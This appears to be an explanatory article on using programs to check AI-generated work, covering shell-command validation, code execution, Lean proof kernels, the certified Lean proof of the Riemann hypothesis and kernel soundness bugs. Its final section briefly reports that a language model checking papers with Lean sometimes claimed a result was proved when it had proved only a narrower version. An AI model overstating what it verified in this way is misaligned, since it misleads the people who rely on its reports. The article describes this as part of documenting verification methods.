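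Copying a program's output is also an exact task. Gemini represents each digit as a separate token, so it has to copy a hundred-digit total one digit at a time. If it copied each digit with 99.99% reliability, it would still get about one in a hundred of these totals wrong. Developers can avoid this by having the surrounding software display that output directly.

The model also has to write the right expression, and even `%` works differently across languages. To find which weekday came 100 days before a Monday, a program might compute `-100 % 7`. In Python the result is 5, and five days after Monday is Saturday, which is correct. In JavaScript and C the result is −2, because the remainder takes the sign of the number being divided. Counting back two days from Monday also gives Saturday, but a program that needs a number from 0 to 6 would fail or pick the wrong day. Both results are valid,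 so the model has to recall which convention the language uses.

### Checking each step

A program can also check a model's work instead of doing it. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes such a system for arithmetic modulo 11. A small transformer simplifies an expression with up to 20 operations, one operation at a time. At each step it proposes 16 candidates, and the checker accepts only one that agrees with the correct working. If every candidate fails, the system removes the last accepted step and tries that position again with that step excluded.

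To estimate how much this could help, suppose that each proposal has an even chance of being right, independently of the others. A model working alone would complete 20 steps correctly about once in a million attempts. With 16 proposals per step, there is a 1 in 65,536 chance that all of them are wrong, so the system would get stuck on only about one in 3,300 20-step problems, even if it never returned to an earlier step. LeCun's argument about growing errors leaves out this kind of recovery.

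The proposals may not be independent, though. If a model strongly favours one wrong remainder, as GPT-4.1 often did, all 16 samples could give much the same answer. The checker in this experiment also has the full solution, and in practice anyone who had that wouldn't need the model. A checker for long division wouldn't need the solution, because it could confirm that 455 = 7 × 57 + 56 and that 56 is less than 57.

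### Checking a command before it runs

Althoubi built a checker for shell commands that doesn't use a language model. He tested it on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A fifth were valid commands from tldr, a human-maintained collection of examples. He made the rest invalid by altering commands in four ways, with equal numbers of each.

| Fault | How the checker looks for it | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
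| broken syntax | `bash -n`, which parses a command without running it | 100% |
| a program that doesn't exist | `which`, which searches the folders where the shell looks for programs | 100% |
| a long option that doesn't exist | a list of options taken from the program's help text and manual | 91.6% |
| a short option that doesn't exist | the same list | 91.6% |

Overall, the checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Once it has collected a program's options, it takes a few milliseconds to check each command.

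The checks for syntax and program names raised no false alarms in the test. Bash runs the command, so if its parser rejects the text, the command can't run. The shell also can't start a program that isn't there. Outside the test, these checks can raise false alarms, because `bash -n` rejects an unfinished fragment that a user means to complete, and `which` misses shortcuts that users have defined.

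All 198 false alarms came from the check on options. Each flagged option was real, but the checker had failed to extract it from the documentation. In Althoubi's example, grep accepts the British spelling `--colour`, which a list of options might omit. The GNU rule on abbreviations would presumably cause false alarms too, since `--recurs` is valid but appears in no manual. When the checker could extract no options for a program, it accepted the command, and this accounts for most of the invented options it missed.

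The perfect scores for two of the faults are less impressive than they look, because Althoubi confirmed that the altered commands were invalid with `which` and `bash -n`, the same two tests the checker applied. He reduced false alarms to 7.0% by ignoring words of several letters after a single hyphen, which may be either one option or a group of short ones. This caused no loss of detection, but none of his invented options had that form. Models do make mistakes of this kind, because some real tools have options such as `-aesKey`.

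The warnings are less useful when a model makes fewer mistakes. Four-fifths of the test commands were invalid. If only 50 of every 1,000 commands from a model were invalid, the checker would flag about 48 of them along with 95 valid ones, so two warnings in three would be false. Althoubi therefore proposes blocking a command only when it fails the syntax or program check, and just warning about a suspicious option. He tried only 42 commands written by a real model, all of them valid, so the study doesn't measure how many of a model's own mistakes the checker would catch. Those mistakes probably involve options more often than the mistakes in the test did, since models tend to choose the right program but get its options wrong.

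### Running the code as a test

Running a command or program is an even simpler check. *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), argues that invented functions do little harm because anyone who runs the code gets an error immediately. The user can then correct the name or give the error message to the model, and some coding systems do this automatically. An invented fact in an essay produces no such message. Willison worries much more about code that runs but does the wrong thing, and he advises people to test all the code a model writes.

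An error message can contain the correction. According to GNU's *Using Less Space through Compression*, tar needs a decompression option only when it reads a compressed archive from a pipe or from certain tape drives. If the option is missing, tar stops and prints "Archive is compressed. Use -z option".

Not every invented name produces an error, however. *LLM generated code with hallucinated predicate options*, a post on the forum for the programming language SWI-Prolog, describes code in which a model had written

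`db_attach('example.pl', [access(readonly)])`

This code attaches a file of stored facts to a program, with an option that seems to protect the file from changes. The option doesn't exist, but many SWI-Prolog operations ignore options they don't recognise, so the code compiled and ran without error. A reader could reasonably have believed that the program couldn't change the file.

The developer found the problem only while investigating failed tests by hand. The model had also written those tests, and the developer was trying to make them cover all the code. According to the post, the mistake would probably have gone unnoticed for longer without that effort.

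Althoubi calls this kind of mistake a silent failure, meaning that an action has the wrong effect and nothing signals the error. The Prolog case supports Willison's advice to test code, but it is an exception to his claim that running code exposes invented names at once. Whether it does depends on the software. Standard Unix programs have to reject an unknown option, while many SWI-Prolog operations accept it and continue.

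Running code can miss an invented name or reveal it too late. Python doesn't look up a function until it reaches the line that calls it, so an invented function in a rarely used part of a program can go unnoticed for months. An invented package installs without an error if a stranger has registered the name. If a script deletes an old backup and then uses an invented option to make a new one, the error message appears after the old backup is gone. Checking the script before running it could prevent that.

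### How a proof checker works

Lean, the language of the Riemann proof, takes checking furthest. A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof, and both are computer code. Here is a small one:

`example : 1025 % 57 = 56 := rfl`

The statement comes before the sign `:=` and the proof after it. The proof, `rfl`, makes Lean compute both sides and check that they are equal. If a model wrote 59 instead of 56, Lean would report an error. A part of Lean called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, so it doesn't matter how a model found the proof or how many wrong attempts came first.

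This is now practical on a very large scale. According to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 years of combined work. It was about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days.

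Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, under half of them with Lean code. Nobody can read that much code, and ordinary mathematical prose can still contain small slips that make an exact answer wrong. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code.

### Certifying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

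Alpöge released the Riemann proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof on the Lean community blog. They used four criteria from the Xena Project, each of which rules out a different way such a proof could mislead.

| What could be wrong | How the communities ruled it out |
|---|---|
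| The formal statement might not be the Riemann hypothesis. | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. |
| The code might not compile. | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. |
| The code might prove some other theorem. | Two independent programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical. |
| The proof might contain an invalid step. | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. |

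The Riemann hypothesis is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, have a real part of exactly 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described a formal version of this statement more than a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have made the problem easier by wording it differently.

Other mathematicians published their own checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, the assumptions that ordinary Lean proofs may use. The axioms matter because a Lean proof can introduce extra ones, so a careless or dishonest author could assume the result to be proved. Rubinstein repeated the checks on other computers and used an independent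 kernel to check the roughly 1.5 million definitions and results on which the theorems depend.

None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. The draft still left thirteen necessary claims unproved and relied on the Lean code for assurance that they could be proved.

### When the checker is wrong

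A checker is a program too, so it can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a serious one in Lean's kernel, which failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. (The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd.) Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan used the same gap to prove a contradiction, from which any statement would follow. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

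The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different programming language, because of an unrelated bug. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, but the test used a week-old version that still contained it. Two checkers therefore give much better protection than one, but only if both are up to date.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four extra kernels that now come with Lean. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. A fault in the software that compiles con-leche could still cause errors, so a second version, con-ron, runs on different underlying software. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis,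 so a false proof would have had to get past them as well as the official kernel.

### Whether it is the right statement or command

Even a perfect checker tests only what someone has written down. The command `grep -rl Copyright .` passes all of Althoubi's checks even when the user wanted files without a copyright notice, which requires `-L`. Althoubi says his checker doesn't test whether a command does what the user intended. A user could find the mistake by trying the command on a small folder where the right answer is obvious.

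The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* likewise warns that Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one its author intended. The Xena Project gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that, for natural numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

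No correct kernel would accept a proof of that version, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. A statement that is too narrow is more dangerous because it may be true and easy to prove. If someone formalised Fermat's theorem only for the case where a and b are equal and positive, a short argument about roots of 2 would prove it. Lean would accept the proof, and a reader who saw only that it had passed might think it covered the whole theorem.

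Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the Xena Project found about 38 where the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. In *KAPPA*, Wang (2026) found that a language model checking statistics papers with Lean sometimes reported a result as proved when it had proved only a narrower version. Wang's own system compares each formal statement with the paper before any agent tries to prove it, and none of its verdicts went beyond the Lean evidence. That comparison still depends on language models reading the paper correctly.

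Even a person would sometimes struggle to make the comparison. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. To be sure what the code proves, a reader would have to read about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.
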